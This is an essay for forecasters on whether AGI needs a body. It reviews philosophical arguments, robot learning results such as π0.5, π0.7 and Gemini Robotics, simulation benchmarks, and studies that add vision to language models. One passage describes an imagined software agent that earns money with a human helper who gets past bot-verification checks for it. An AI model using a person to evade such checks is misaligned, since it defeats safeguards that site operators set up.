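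Chalmers goes further and asks whether something could think without ever having had senses. He calls such a being a pure thinker and starts with one that thinks only about arithmetic. It judges that one plus one is two and later proves that there are infinitely many primes. He finds this conceivable, and he takes what is conceivable to be possible unless there is a reason to think otherwise.

Chalmers then looks for a theory that would defeat the argument. One holds that all concepts are partly made of sensory experience. Others hold that all thinking partly consists of relations with the environment, or of processes in the body. He finds it plausible that each theory is true of some thoughts, but implausible that any is true of all thoughts. For example, the concept of two doesn't seem to need any sense, even though the concept of red may need sight.

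Chalmers doubts that a pure thinker could fully grasp "red", "painful" or "loud", and it couldn't understand how to ride a bicycle as a cyclist does. Language would let it think about much more, including Obama and water, but wouldn't give it the full experience of colour.

Chalmers admits that his arguments are quick and far from conclusive. The step most open to challenge is the one from conceivable to possible. We can imagine thinking without senses partly because we don't know what thinking consists of, just as someone ignorant of chemistry might imagine water without hydrogen. A later discovery might show that thinking requires sensing. Chalmers considers such a discovery possible but sees no good candidate for it now.

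He rejects one argument against thought in language models but doesn't claim that they think. A forecaster who accepts his conclusion and defines AGI by mental work has no reason to treat a robot's failure as a barrier to AGI. A robot's success could still matter if the same training improved software.

### Grounding without a robot

Ma and Narayanan build on Harnad's point to argue that intelligence needs grounding but not a body. They draw four properties from five published definitions of intelligence: motivation, prediction, an understanding of causes, and learning from experience. They accept that prediction needs no grounding, since language models predict text very well without it. They argue that the other three properties require an agent to rank outcomes by a standard outside its own symbols, and to act and see what changes. They think a digital environment with consistent rules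 can make this possible.

They illustrate it with an imagined software agent that must earn a certain amount of money in a fixed time. The agent sells small programs and data work online, compares what each method earns and shifts its effort accordingly. A human helper transfers the money, verifies identities and gets past checks for bots. The helper only follows instructions, so the ideas are the agent's, but the agent still relies on a person with a body, which slightly weakens the example as an argument that general intelligence doesn't need one.

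The conclusion also depends on the four properties, and Ma and Narayanan acknowledge that other interpretations of the terms could lead to a different one. For example, they deny that intelligence requires physical intuition, so someone whose definition of AGI includes building a model car will disagree with them.

They concede in passing that they expect AI to arise *first* from embodiment, because a digital environment as rich as the physical world is so hard to build, and this matters more for a timeline than their main thesis. If they are right, the date of AGI could depend on robotics even though AGI doesn't logically require robots. But their own examples give some reason to doubt this. Language models that use software tools already act, get feedback and perform better as a result, and the work in many desk jobs is actually done in a digital environment.

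Someone who thinks general intelligence needs a body should ask whether a successful robot learned something that software couldn't have learned from digital feedback. A robot that acts for years and still can't work out what its actions cause would count against that view, because interaction is supposed to teach this.

The AI researcher Yann LeCun also thinks text is not enough. In a 2022 article with the philosopher Jacob Browning, he wrote that the knowledge of language models "begins and ends with more words". He proposes a world model, an internal simulator that predicts what will happen next, which a machine could learn largely by watching video. Work that Ma and Narayanan cite gives this some support. In it, AI systems learned physical concepts such as gravity from visual input alone.

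The main objection is that watching shows which things happen together, while planning requires knowing what an action would cause. Bakshi cites research in which children as young as two discovered causes by trying things out. A system that watches videos of people pushing and dropping objects can learn from their experiments, but it can't choose the experiment that would settle its own uncertainty.

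LeCun's supporters should therefore look at how a robot was trained. If it handled unfamiliar scenes using a model trained mostly on video, with very little robot data, this would suggest that the part they think is missing from AI is within reach, even for AGI without a body. The same performance after thousands of hours of teleoperation, in which a human steers the robot, would be much weaker evidence of this. If robots trained on video kept misjudging what happens when they push something, LeCun's supporters should start to doubt that learning from video is enough.

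### What human concepts owe to the body

Much of the evidence that intelligence needs a body is about humans. In a July 2026 preprint reviewing the literature, Bakshi relies on the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson, who trace abstract ideas to bodily ones. For example, we speak of "grasping" an argument and think of "more" as higher up. Bakshi also cites the neurologist Antonio Damasio's patients, who kept their logical abilities but made poor decisions after losing access to signals from their bodies.

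Bakshi concludes that human concepts rest on sensing and movement, but that the stronger claim, that general intelligence requires a body, "goes beyond the available evidence". This seems right. Damasio's patients show that a brain that evolved to use bodily signals works badly without them, but a machine designed to make decisions in other ways might not need them. Bakshi still includes embodiment in a list of requirements that is supposed to cover only what *any* general intelligence would need, and the evidence doesn't justify including it.

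Pothos and Widdows are also torn. They write that our idea of general intelligence shouldn't depend on one kind of body and could ideally cover agents with no body, yet they make embodiment one of their four elements of intelligence. Their reason is that bodies have needs that drive behaviour, whereas chatbots have no needs and so no curiosity. Ma and Narayanan would answer that survival is just one very difficult goal and that a machine could have another.

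Bakshi's moderate position is that a body provides mental structures that text alone can't. Today's robots hardly test it, since they learn language first and movement second, the reverse of a child's development. A success by one of them leaves open whether concepts built up through a body are any better, and so does a failure. A robot that developed in the child's order and then outperformed text-trained systems at mental work would be real evidence. (Researchers have compared systems trained with and without sight or touch, which is a smaller version of the same test.)

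### When a forecaster is unsure

Few forecasters will be certain about any of this, and they don't have to be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives the embodiment thesis a 20% chance of being true. If it is true, they put AGI by 2035 at 10%, and a certain robotics result would raise that to 30%. If it is false, they put AGI by 2035 at 40% with or without the result. Their overall forecast then changes as follows:

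before the result: 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.40 = 34%

after the result: 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.40 = 38%

This forecaster should raise their forecast by four percentage points, compared with 20 for someone who was sure of the thesis. This calculation assumes that the result is not evidence for or against the thesis itself. If the robot succeeded because of concepts learned from text, the forecaster might cut their confidence in the thesis from 20% to 10%. The forecast would then rise to 39%, partly because AGI may not need robots at all.

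## Robot experiments: do skills carry over to new places, objects and tasks?

A robot that repeats a practised movement is poor evidence of general ability, since factory robots have done that for decades. The experiments that might bear on AGI test generalisation, which means succeeding in places, with objects or at tasks that were absent from training. Putting plates into an unfamiliar sink is a much smaller step than doing a chore for which the robot has no examples, so the strength of the evidence depends on what was new in the experiment and who chose it.

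### How a vision-language-action model works

Most of the strongest recent results come from vision-language-action models. Developers build these from a vision-language model, a network already trained on images and text from the web. Physical Intelligence built π0.7 on a version of Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network (Ai, Amin and colleagues, *π0.7*, 2026).

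The developers then collect recordings of robots at work, many of them made by teleoperation. At each moment, a recording contains the camera images, the positions of the robot's joints, a written instruction and the movements that came next. Training adjusts the network to make this quantity as large as possible, averaged over the recordings:

log P(next movements | camera images, joint positions, instruction)

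The network improves by giving a higher probability to the action the robot took next in the recording, much as a language model improves by giving a higher probability to the next word. The formula does not measure whether the robot finishes the task.

If the recordings include clumsy attempts, a network trained this way will learn to be clumsy. Ai and colleagues kept such recordings, including outright failures, but labelled them with their speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. When the robot is working, they ask the model for quality 5 and no mistakes. They tested this by training eight laundry-folding models, with and without the labels, on increasing shares of their recordings. The labelled models kept improving as worse recordings were added, while the unlabelled ones could get worse.

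A person gives the model an order such as "clean the kitchen", and the model writes down a smaller step, such as opening the fridge door. An attached network then refines random numbers into 50 movement commands over five rounds. The robot carries out 15 or 25 of these before the model computes the next 50 from new camera images. Most of the company's robots carry out 50 commands a second, so they move for at most half a second on each set. π0.7 can also use a picture from a separate image-generating model that shows how the scene should look a few seconds later.

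Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, the paper on the company's earlier model, write the split between steps and movements as a product:

P(step and movements | images, order) = P(step | images, order) × P(movements | images, step)

To choose a step, a robot needs to know what sinks and plates are for, and much of that knowledge can come from the web. It also needs skill with its particular arm to make the movements. When a robot succeeds, it is worth asking whether its knowledge or its movement skill improved.

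### Familiar chores in unfamiliar homes

π0.5, released in April 2025, learned from about 400 hours of recordings of mobile robots in roughly 100 homes. These made up only a small part of its training. In the first stage, 97.6% of the examples came from elsewhere, such as robot arms fixed to a table, laboratory robots and captioned web images.

Physical Intelligence tested its own model in three real homes and a set of mock rooms, none of which were in the training data. The robots put dishes in a sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket, and in the mock rooms they also made beds. Black and colleagues ran ten trials per task and report that the robots succeeded consistently in each home, on tasks that often took two to five minutes.

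Their scores give credit for partial progress. In the dishes task, the robot earns one point for picking up each of four dishes and another for placing it in the sink, so a robot that picked up every dish but put none in the sink would score 50%. They also removed trials they had cancelled because of robot failures, lack of time or other causes. That is reasonable for comparing two models on the same robot, because a broken motor isn't evidence about either model, but it makes the results less useful for estimating how often the dishes get done.

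The paper's best evidence comes from an experiment that varied the number of homes in the training data. Black and colleagues trained versions of the model on recordings from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, keeping the number of training samples equal. Performance in the mock rooms used for testing generally rose with the number of locations. The 104-location model did about as well as a comparison model trained on recordings from the test rooms themselves, which suggests that being in unfamiliar rooms reduced its performance only slightly.

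All four chores were in the training data, however, so the experiment shows only that the robots can do familiar tasks in new places. They still had persistent trouble in some homes. They struggled with unfamiliar drawer handles, blocked their own view of a spill with the arm that was supposed to wipe it, and sometimes opened and closed the same drawer several times. A forecaster who expected learned robots to fail outside the laboratory should be less confident of that after this result. But the developer chose the three homes and did the scoring, so the result is much weaker evidence than a count of failures by outsiders in hundreds of homes would be.

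### Tasks and robots without training examples

Physical Intelligence also ran the tests of π0.7, which were more ambitious. In four unfamiliar kitchens and two unfamiliar bedrooms, the robots had to follow sequences of three to six instructions. Ai and colleagues report a high success rate per instruction, well above that of the company's earlier models. Completing a whole sequence is harder. A robot that followed each instruction correctly 90% of the time would complete a sequence of six only 53% of the time, if its success on each instruction were independent of the others.

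One of their experiments tested whether the robot followed instructions or just repeated what usually happened in the training recordings. In those recordings, robots always put rubbish in the rubbish bin and dishes in the dish bin. Ai and colleagues asked for the opposite. π0.7 did much better than the earlier models, which struggled. When they asked it to move food from the microwave to the fridge, the reverse of what the recordings showed, it needed the generated pictures to succeed.

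In the shirt-folding test, the robot without folding data was a pair of UR5e industrial arms, which are longer and much heavier than the light robots in most of the folding recordings. π0.7 folded a T-shirt with these arms in 80% of trials. It gripped the cloth from straight above, which suits the larger arms, while the people who made the recordings often tilted the gripper, so the model wasn't simply replaying what they did.

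For comparison, ten of the company's most experienced teleoperators tried the same task on the UR5e three times each and succeeded 80.6% of the time. (That figure doesn't quite fit 30 pass-or-fail trials, since 24 successes would be 80.0% and 25 would be 83.3%.) None had folded shirts with this robot before, and they got no practice. So the model matched experts' first attempts at controlling an awkward robot, but it would be much harder to match people folding shirts by hand.

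π0.7 also did some short tasks for which the company hadn't deliberately collected recordings, such as pushing down the plunger of a French press and scooping rice into a cooker. Longer new tasks needed help. According to Ai and colleagues, simply telling the robot to cook a sweet potato would not work, so a person talked it through the job with instructions such as "open the air fryer". They then trained the step-choosing part of the system on these coached sessions, and the robot did about as well without the coach.

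Teaching a robot this way takes little effort, since nobody has to steer its arms. But in the product above, the model supplied only the movements. A human coach planned the steps, and planning is the part of the job that looks most like general intelligence.

Ai and colleagues report success rates that are often above 90% on tasks in the training data, but between 60% and 80% on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. They say they can't be sure which tasks are new, because the recordings cover so many scenes that a related skill may appear under another label. Similar kitchen appliances also appeared in videos of people and in outside data, so the model may be "remixing" skills it already has.

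They reply that this kind of generalisation is essentially remixing, and that the practical consequences are much the same. That seems right for someone who wants a sweet potato cooked. But a forecaster also needs to know how different a new task can be before remixing stops working, and switching from one kitchen appliance to another is a small change.

In their last experiment, they removed the most varied 20% of the robot data from one model's training and a random 20% from another's. The model without the varied data did much worse on new short tasks, although both had the same amount of data. This is good evidence that variety in training data causes generalisation, at least across simple tasks with robot arms.

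### Gemini Robotics and the thousand tasks

Google DeepMind uses one model to plan in language and another, a vision-language-action model, to move the robot. Hansen and Xu, in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, describe the planner as a "high-level brain". Google DeepMind (2026) announced this generation of models in July 2026, along with a smaller model that can adapt to a completely new robot body with a few hours of data.

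Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2* reports uneven results from the company's own tests. A humanoid robot picked up objects from a shelf in 76.3% of attempts, from a table in 68.4% and from the floor in 45.7%. With a different pair of hands, it succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in, a difference that videos of one success at each task would not show.

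*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced the newest version in November 2026. Google tested the model on more than 200 tasks and reported laboratory success rates 30% to 100% higher than the previous version's, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*, which cites the technology site Ars Technica. These must be relative gains, so a robot that used to complete a task 36% of the time would now complete it 47% to 72% of the time.

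Google also reports 96% success at assembling components in car factories, but this doesn't show that a robot can do 200 tasks at that rate. Parada, who leads the company's robotics work, stressed that developers have to choose between the highest accuracy in specific situations and the ability to do a broad range of tasks.

In *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day*, Dreczkowski, Vitiello and colleagues (2025) taught a robot at Imperial College London 1,000 everyday tasks in under 24 hours of a person's time, or less than 87 seconds per task. The robot can learn a task from a single demonstration, while common methods often need hundreds or thousands.

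The method splits each task into two phases, first aligning the gripper with the object and then interacting with it. It also retrieves stored demonstrations similar to the new situation, instead of relying on one network to combine everything it has learned. With fewer than ten demonstrations per task, the split alone made learning about ten times as efficient.

The thousand tasks are further from general ability than they may sound, because a person demonstrated every one of them. The robot then handled new objects of a familiar kind. This result is important for robotics because teaching a robot takes a lot of time. It is weaker evidence about AGI because the gain came from assumptions that suit a robot arm. Writing a contract, for example, has no obvious equivalent of lining up a gripper with a mug.

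### What a few trials can show

A robot's true success rate is how often it would succeed over a very long run of similar trials. If a robot succeeds in 18 of 20 trials, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 97%. A robot with a true rate of 70% would do at least this well about 3.5% of the time, which isn't negligible when many laboratories are testing many tasks. The table gives the 95% Wilson confidence interval for an observed rate of 90%.

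| Successes | Plausible true success rate |
|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 60% to 98% |
| 18 of 20 | 70% to 97% |
| 90 of 100 | 83% to 94% |
| 900 of 1,000 | 88% to 92% |

The comparison between π0.7 (80%) and the teleoperators (80.6%) is therefore less precise than the figures suggest. Ai and colleagues report 30 human trials but don't state in the text how many the robot had. Even if it also had 30, the true rates could differ by about 20 percentage points in either direction. It is fair to call the rates comparable, but not equal.

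Showing that a robot is reliable takes far more trials. To be 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time, researchers would need to see about 300 trials without a failure.

When testing whether a skill generalises, the number of places can matter more than the number of trials. Suppose a robot works in all three homes where it is tested. A hundred trials in each would establish how well it works in those three. But if the homes were picked at random, three successes out of three would still be compatible with a robot that copes with as few as 44% of homes. Likewise, many trials on five new tasks show more about those five than about a sixth.

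### Changing the scene

Simulation makes it practical to run large numbers of trials. LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks for robot arms, has become so easy that it no longer separates the best models, and *See What Matters* (2026) warns that high scores on it can hide weaknesses that appear in real use. In October 2025, two groups published versions of the benchmark that alter the scenes or the instructions.

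*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) tested three models, OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5. Models that had succeeded more than 90% of the time on the standard tasks failed far more often when the objects were moved or the task changed slightly. On one group of tasks with moved objects, π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time and the other two models always failed. A model that fails because a bowl has moved has probably memorised a movement instead of learning to pick up bowls.

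*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei and colleagues, 2025) used 10,030 test tasks with seven kinds of change: the camera's position, the robot's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, noise in the images and the layout of the objects. OpenVLA succeeded in 15.6% of all the tasks and in less than 1% of those with a moved camera. OpenVLA-OFT, a version with better fine-tuning, succeeded in 69.6% of all the tasks.

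Any conclusion from these results that such models only memorise should also take account of work from the following year. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (May 2026) describes a model that expresses movements relative to the current scene instead of a fixed frame. *ΔWAM* (October 2026) uses a model that also predicts how the world will change. Each paper reports its own model's scores on LIBERO-Plus.

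| Model | Source | Changed starting pose | Reworded instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Fei and colleagues, October 2025 | 3.5% | 23.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Fei and colleagues, October 2025 | 31.9% | 79.5% |
| MCF-Proto | *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads*, May 2026 | 66.0% | 80.1% |
| ΔWAM | *ΔWAM*, October 2026 | 96.2% | 91.2% |

The inability to start from a different pose looked like a fundamental weakness in 2025, but a year later it had almost disappeared from this benchmark. Some of the gain may come from researchers designing models with a public test in mind. *ΔWAM* also states that its method doesn't by itself handle changes of viewpoint or large rearrangements of objects.

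LIBERO-Plus changes the scene around a task the model has already practised. In *LIBERO-PRO*, performance collapsed partly because the tasks themselves changed. A high score on LIBERO-Plus therefore doesn't show whether newer models can handle changed tasks, which matter more for a claim about general ability.

Independent tests on real robots are rarer. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and Lee, 2025) set up a network of evaluators at seven academic institutions, who were free to use different tasks and surroundings. They compared seven general robot models in pairs over more than 600 trials. Atreya and colleagues found that these comparisons ranked the models more accurately than the usual tests run in one place.

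Developers would find it hard to tune a robot for tasks that strangers will choose later, so this is much closer to what a forecaster needs. It isn't fully independent, since Karl Pertsch later also co-wrote the π0.7 paper. But a ranking shows only which model is better. The top model might still fail at half of what people ask it to do, so a forecaster would also want the success rates.

### In which direction does transfer run?

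If AGI is defined only by mental abilities, even a robot that passed all of these tests would matter mainly if its training also improved other abilities. Researchers call this effect transfer, and nearly all the evidence for it here shows general AI improving robots.

Google's PaLM-E, from 2023, is the best-known early example. It connected a large language model to camera images and robot sensor readings. A year earlier, DeepMind's Gato had combined text, games and robot control in one network. PaLM-E did better on robot tasks when its training also included ordinary images and text than when it trained on robot tasks alone.

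*Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes how Gemini 2.0, a general model, could do some of this by writing code to control a robot, even though it hadn't been fine-tuned on recordings of robot movements.

Black and colleagues trained π0.5 without the web data and found no significant difference in how well it did household chores. But this version was significantly worse at choosing the next step and at following instructions about unfamiliar kinds of object, such as a funnel or safety goggles. Removing the recordings from other kinds of robot did hurt performance on the chores.

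This ablation probably understates what web data contributes. Every version of π0.5 began as a vision-language model that had already learned from the web, and removing the web data from later training doesn't remove that knowledge.

A newer model, described in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), keeps its vision-language model frozen, so that robot training can't change it, and attaches a small network for movement. On LIBERO-Plus, its performance didn't drop when the instructions were reworded, because the language part dealt with the new wording before it reached the movement part. It also scored 18.3 points higher overall than a similar design with a frozen vision-language model, making better use of the knowledge available to both.

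The general model inside such a robot is frozen, so it doesn't change as the robot learns. This matters for forecasting because the robot's experience can't have improved that model, however well the robot performs.

### Does robot training help or harm general ability?

Evidence for transfer in the other direction would matter much more for AGI timelines. Black and colleagues come closest to providing it in a test of planning. They compared several ways of choosing the robot's next step and found that GPT-4, which had no training on robot data, did worst. π0.5 did best, slightly better than a human expert who chose the steps.

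So training on robot data can improve reasoning about what this robot should do next. GPT-4 had to choose from a list of common steps without having learned what the robot could do. It is also an old model, and a current one might do better. The experiments on π0.5 and π0.7 measure what robots do. Black and colleagues didn't test whether π0.5 had become better at planning a journey or finding an error in a budget, and Ai and colleagues didn't test π0.7 on anything like that.

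There is some evidence that training a language model to control robots can harm its language ability. "PaLM-E: An Embodied Multimodal Language Model" compares the model's language ability before and after training on a mixture of images, text and robot tasks. The smallest version lost about 87% of its performance at generating language, while the largest, with 562 billion parameters, lost about 4%. Robot data was only part of the mixture, so the loss can't all be attributed to it. The result suggests that a large model can learn to control robots without forgetting much else.

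Developers now take precautions against such losses. Black and colleagues kept web data in the last stage of training to preserve the model's knowledge of language and images. In π0.7, the network that produces the movements can read from the language model, but its training errors don't alter the language model, which still learns from a simplified code for the movements. These precautions are sensible, but they would be unnecessary if robot training reliably improved general ability.

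The lack of a published gain isn't strong evidence that none exists, because robotics companies have little reason to look for one. They sell robots, so a small improvement at bookkeeping would have little commercial value to them.

### What a result would have to show

Under a definition of AGI that includes physical work, a robot result is directly relevant if the robot does tasks that were absent from its training and outsiders choose those tasks and count the failures. Outsiders can't easily search a company's recordings for related skills, so the best test tasks would be invented after training ended. π0.7 meets part of this standard because it did some new tasks, though at a reduced success rate, but its developer chose and scored them.

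Even a perfect score on that test would not be enough for someone who defines AGI by mental work, because it wouldn't show whether robot experience improves ability outside robotics. The missing experiment is an ablation that tests this, and it wouldn't be hard to design. A laboratory could continue training two copies of the same vision-language model for equally long, one with robot recordings in the mixture and one with other data in their place. It would then give both copies problems that involve no robot, from predicting whether a pile of boxes will fall to planning a project or checking accounts.

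If the robot-trained copy did better only on the boxes, robot data would seem to be a useful source of physical knowledge, and timelines should move slightly at most. A clear gain on the accounts, repeated by another laboratory and with larger models, would be surprising and should change the forecast of anyone who thought software lacked something only robots could provide. Equal performance by the two copies would count against that view, especially if the robot data was plentiful and varied.

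A third copy could be trained on the videos from the robot recordings, but not the recorded movements. If it improved as much as the copy trained on both, the benefit would come from video, which doesn't require building a robot.

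## Do sight and touch improve general ability?

Researchers have already run simpler tests of what one kind of data contributes, mostly by adding pictures to the training of language models.

Adding a sense lets a system handle more kinds of input. A language model connected to a camera, for example, can describe a photograph. For an AGI timeline, it matters more whether the model also gets better at things that need no camera, such as grammar, planning or keeping track of facts. If it does, work on robots that see and touch may be supplying something that software lacks. Otherwise, the new sense has only added to the tasks the model can do.

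### A fair test for a sense

The quantity to measure is simple:

gain from a sense = score of the model trained with it − score of the model trained without it

To test whether sight or touch improves general ability, researchers have to score systems on tasks that don't use that sense. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* describes one approach, which compares text-only systems with grounded ones on tasks where both receive and produce only text. The two systems should also have the same design, training text and amount of computation, or a difference in one of those could explain the gain.

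Keeping the text equal is difficult because models usually learn from pictures with captions, which add text. *Does Vision-and-Language Pretraining Improve Lexical Grounding?* (2021) addressed this by training comparison models on the same captions and transcribed speech without the images. In *Acquiring Linguistic Knowledge from Multimodal Input*, Amariucai and Warstadt (2024) list the 2021 paper's commonsense reasoning result among several negative findings about adding vision.

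Keeping text equal can also conflict with keeping computation equal, because processing pictures takes computation that a text-only model could use on more text. A comparison with equal text shows whether pictures contain something useful that the text lacks. If computation is equal instead, the comparison shows whether training on pictures is a better use of it than training on more text. A developer who is running out of good text should care more about the comparison with equal text.

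Blind children provide a rough human version of the test. Hu, Mueller and colleagues (2024) note in *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* that blind children learn language largely without difficulty, although research has linked sight to faster learning. So a sense might speed up learning without being necessary for the ability. But blind children still hear, touch and move, so they are a poor guide to a system that has only text.

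### Pictures and child-sized amounts of text

The BabyLM challenge is a yearly competition to train language models on no more than 100 million words, which is more than children hear by age 13. In the first competition, one track let entrants add data other than language. According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), models in that track tended to do worse than those in the smallest text-only track.

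The organisers added a separate track for text and images in 2024. They supplied 2.9 million images and 100 million words, half of them from captions, and tested the models on language as well as vision. Three teams entered eight models, and none beat the organisers' baselines, the simple models that entrants were supposed to improve on.

One of the language tests gives a model pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and checks whether it assigns the grammatical one a higher probability. Guessing would score 50%. In the 100-million-word track, Hu and colleagues report 70.9% for their best image-and-text baseline and 69.2% for their best text-only baseline. We can't credit the images for that small lead, because the two models also differed in design and training text. The winning text-only entry scored 86.1%, so a better training method made a far bigger difference than images did.

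The image track had one entry in 2025. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that it scored 49.0 on the language tasks, against 55.8 for the better of the two image-and-text baselines, and did much worse than both on the vision tasks. A separate workshop paper reported scores above the baselines, and its authors pointed out that the organisers' image data might be holding models back.

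The organisers then dropped the track for 2026. Gul, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) explain in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* that the track had too few entries and that none had outperformed the baselines. Entrants may still use images in the text tracks, where the tests cover only language. This is arguably a better way to find out whether vision helps, since a team now has a reason to add images only if they improve its language scores.

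Several teams in the competition tried to make vision useful for language and failed. This is some evidence that vision doesn't help, but there were too few entries to show that it is useless for language.

### Closer comparisons

In *Model Merging to Maintain Language-Only Performance in Developmentally Plausible Multimodal Models*, Takmaz, Bylinina and Dotlačil (2025) trained two models with the same design and the same random starting values, one on text alone and the other on text and images. The text-only model scored 74.8% on the grammar test, and the model trained with images scored 73.8%. The model trained with images did better on two other text-only tests, one on keeping track of which objects were in which boxes and one on everyday physical and social facts.

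Those tests need no pictures, so their results are the best sign in the BabyLM work of a gain outside vision. But only the model with images was also trained on the captions, and Takmaz and colleagues suggest that long descriptions of scenes may have helped. The study lacked a control model trained on the captions with a black rectangle in place of each picture. The team already used black rectangles for text that had no picture, so adding this control wouldn't have been hard.

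Amariucai and Warstadt came closer to the fair test. They trained eight models from scratch on Wikipedia, varying the number of words and the number of images independently. The models used FLAVA, a design with separate parts for text, images and the two together. They kept a text-only task throughout training to stop the models from forgetting complex language while learning from captions. The table gives the models' scores on the grammar test and on a set of language-understanding tests.

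| Images in training | Grammar, 10 million words | Understanding, 10 million words | Grammar, 100 million words | Understanding, 100 million words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.0 | 65.5 | 71.3 | 70.4 |
| 40,000 | 64.0 | 64.7 | 70.5 | 69.2 |
| 400,000 | 63.3 | 65.2 | 71.9 | 68.9 |
| 4 million | 64.5 | 65.8 | 70.9 | 69.1 |

Ten times as much text raised the grammar score by more than 7 points. Adding four million images raised it by about half a point with the smaller amount of text and lowered it by about the same with the larger amount. Amariucai and Warstadt conclude that images didn't harm language but didn't consistently help it either.

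The researchers had the resources to train each model only once, so differences of a point may be luck. They compared the version of each model that best predicted held-out text, which meant the models received different amounts of computation. With 100 million words, the text-only model reached that point after about 23,800 training steps, while the others took between 12,300 and 16,500. This is a reasonable way to compare what the models can learn, but it doesn't show which learns more from the same amount of computation.

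The type of data may also matter. *Does Vision Accelerate Hierarchical Generalization in Neural Language Learners?* (2023) tested whether images help a model learn that a verb agrees with its subject. Images helped when the data was artificial, but gave only a limited advantage when the pictures and captions were natural. Real captions often mention things outside the picture, which makes it harder to link the words to what is visible. The results suggest that vision could help in principle, but that current models can't get that benefit from messy data.

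### Learning words through a child's camera

A child's view of the world is messier still. In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera on one child's head, paired with what people said to the child. Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, describe the method. One part of the network turns a video frame into a list of numbers *v*, and another turns an utterance into a list *u*. Training increases the probability of matching each frame *i* with the right utterance from a batch:

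P(utterance *i* | frame *i*) = exp(*v*ᵢ · *u*ᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(*v*ᵢ · *u*ⱼ / τ)

The product *v* · *u* is large when the two lists are similar, and τ controls how much small differences in similarity count. The training does the same from utterances to frames. If people often say "ball" when a ball is in view, the network gradually gives the word and the object similar numbers.

The network had to choose which of four pictures matched a word. It did well on 22 categories from the child's own videos and modestly on 64 categories in new pictures. Vong and Lake later used about 500 hours of video from three children and found that the method worked for each child, though better for some than for others.

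*Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (Frank, Tan and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to 2,441 hours of video from 48 children. The best model chose the right picture 81.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. But the part of that model that processes images had already been trained on about 1.7 billion images, mostly from the internet. Models whose vision was trained only on the children's videos scored far lower, although their vision was good enough to sort the clean test photographs almost perfectly.

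Most of the useful information came from a small share of the recordings. An automatic check found that the speech referred to something visible in only about 10% of the frames. A model trained on just those frames scored 88.8%, better than one trained on all the frames.

Choosing a picture is a visual task, so none of these scores shows a general gain. Frank and colleagues also compared how the models related nouns to one another with adults' judgments, a test that doesn't depend on pictures. The highest correlation was 0.31 for the model with vision and 0.45 for a simple text-only model trained on the same utterances. Vision still helped account for the human judgments after the researchers controlled for the text-only model, so the two sources may complement each other. The two models learn in different ways, however, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of vision.

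The experiment weakens the argument from childhood in one respect. By their first birthday, children have had more hours of experience than these models but recognise few of the test words. They then improve much faster than the models do as they gain experience. Adding a camera to a network didn't reproduce that burst of learning, whatever its cause.

### What is missing from models trained on text

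If sight and touch supply something that language can't, models without them should have gaps where the senses matter. Xu and colleagues (2025) looked for these gaps by comparing language models' ratings of words with human ratings. People rate, for example, how strongly they associate a word with touch or with hand movements, and researchers put the same questions to a model.

*The Grounding Gap* (2026) summarises the study as finding that the models agreed well with people on features that don't involve the senses or movement, and less well on those that do. An early version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), found that language alone could provide much of what people know about the emotional side of words, but only "impoverished" knowledge of their sensory and motor side. It also suggested that a system might need only some of the senses to form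 humanlike concepts.

This is evidence that sensory input teaches models something about the senses. We can infer little from it about reasoning, because a model could misjudge how much people associate a word with their feet and still draft a good contract. The sensory gap may also be less fundamental than it looks. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites work in which researchers trained language models further on some of the human ratings, without adding sight or touch, and the models then gave noticeably better ratings. The models may have learned to connect knowledge they already had to the rating scale, or they may only have learned to imitate the raters.

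*The Grounding Gap* looks beyond sensory words to abstract concepts. It repeats two experiments in which people listed the properties of concepts, using 21 language models, and finds a large and consistent difference between the models' descriptions and people's. People draw on bodily sensations, social situations and feelings even for abstract nouns. The researchers also found internal features in Google's Gemma models that correspond to such experiences, so the models do contain some of this information.

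A difference from people isn't necessarily a weakness, though. If a model explains justice without mentioning feelings but applies the concept correctly, the difference doesn't delay AGI under a definition based on what a system can do. To show that the difference matters, someone would have to find a task that models fail because of it, then show that sensory training fixes the failure. *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations* (Ciaccio and Rinaldi, 2025) presents such models as a tool for separating what language and the senses contribute to human concepts, which is a different question from what an AI system needs.

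### Video and touch

Still pictures don't show how things change, so supporters of world models expect more from video. *Embodied AI Agents* (Fung, Bachrach and colleagues, 2025) presents the argument by researchers at Meta that a model that predicts the next word or pixel uses much of its capacity on detail that doesn't matter for planning. A video of a falling cup contains millions of pixels, but planning mainly requires predicting that the cup will hit the floor.

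Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in 2025, learns by predicting a compressed description of the hidden parts of a video instead of their exact pixels. If the description keeps a cup's position but leaves out the pattern on it, training can focus on predicting what will happen next.

Fung and colleagues also describe their own benchmark for predicting and planning actions. Language models and diffusion models, which generate images, did poorly on it. Models that combine vision and language did better but still invented steps in their plans. Because the plans concern physical scenes, models that can see have an advantage unrelated to reasoning, so their higher scores are not clear evidence of a general gain in planning. The same problem applies to video models that answer questions about causes in a video.

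To show a wider benefit, researchers could describe similar problems in words and compare a language model that had learned from video with one that hadn't. Better answers about falling cups would suggest only that the model had learned physics from video, so, as with robot data, the test would also need problems with no physical content.

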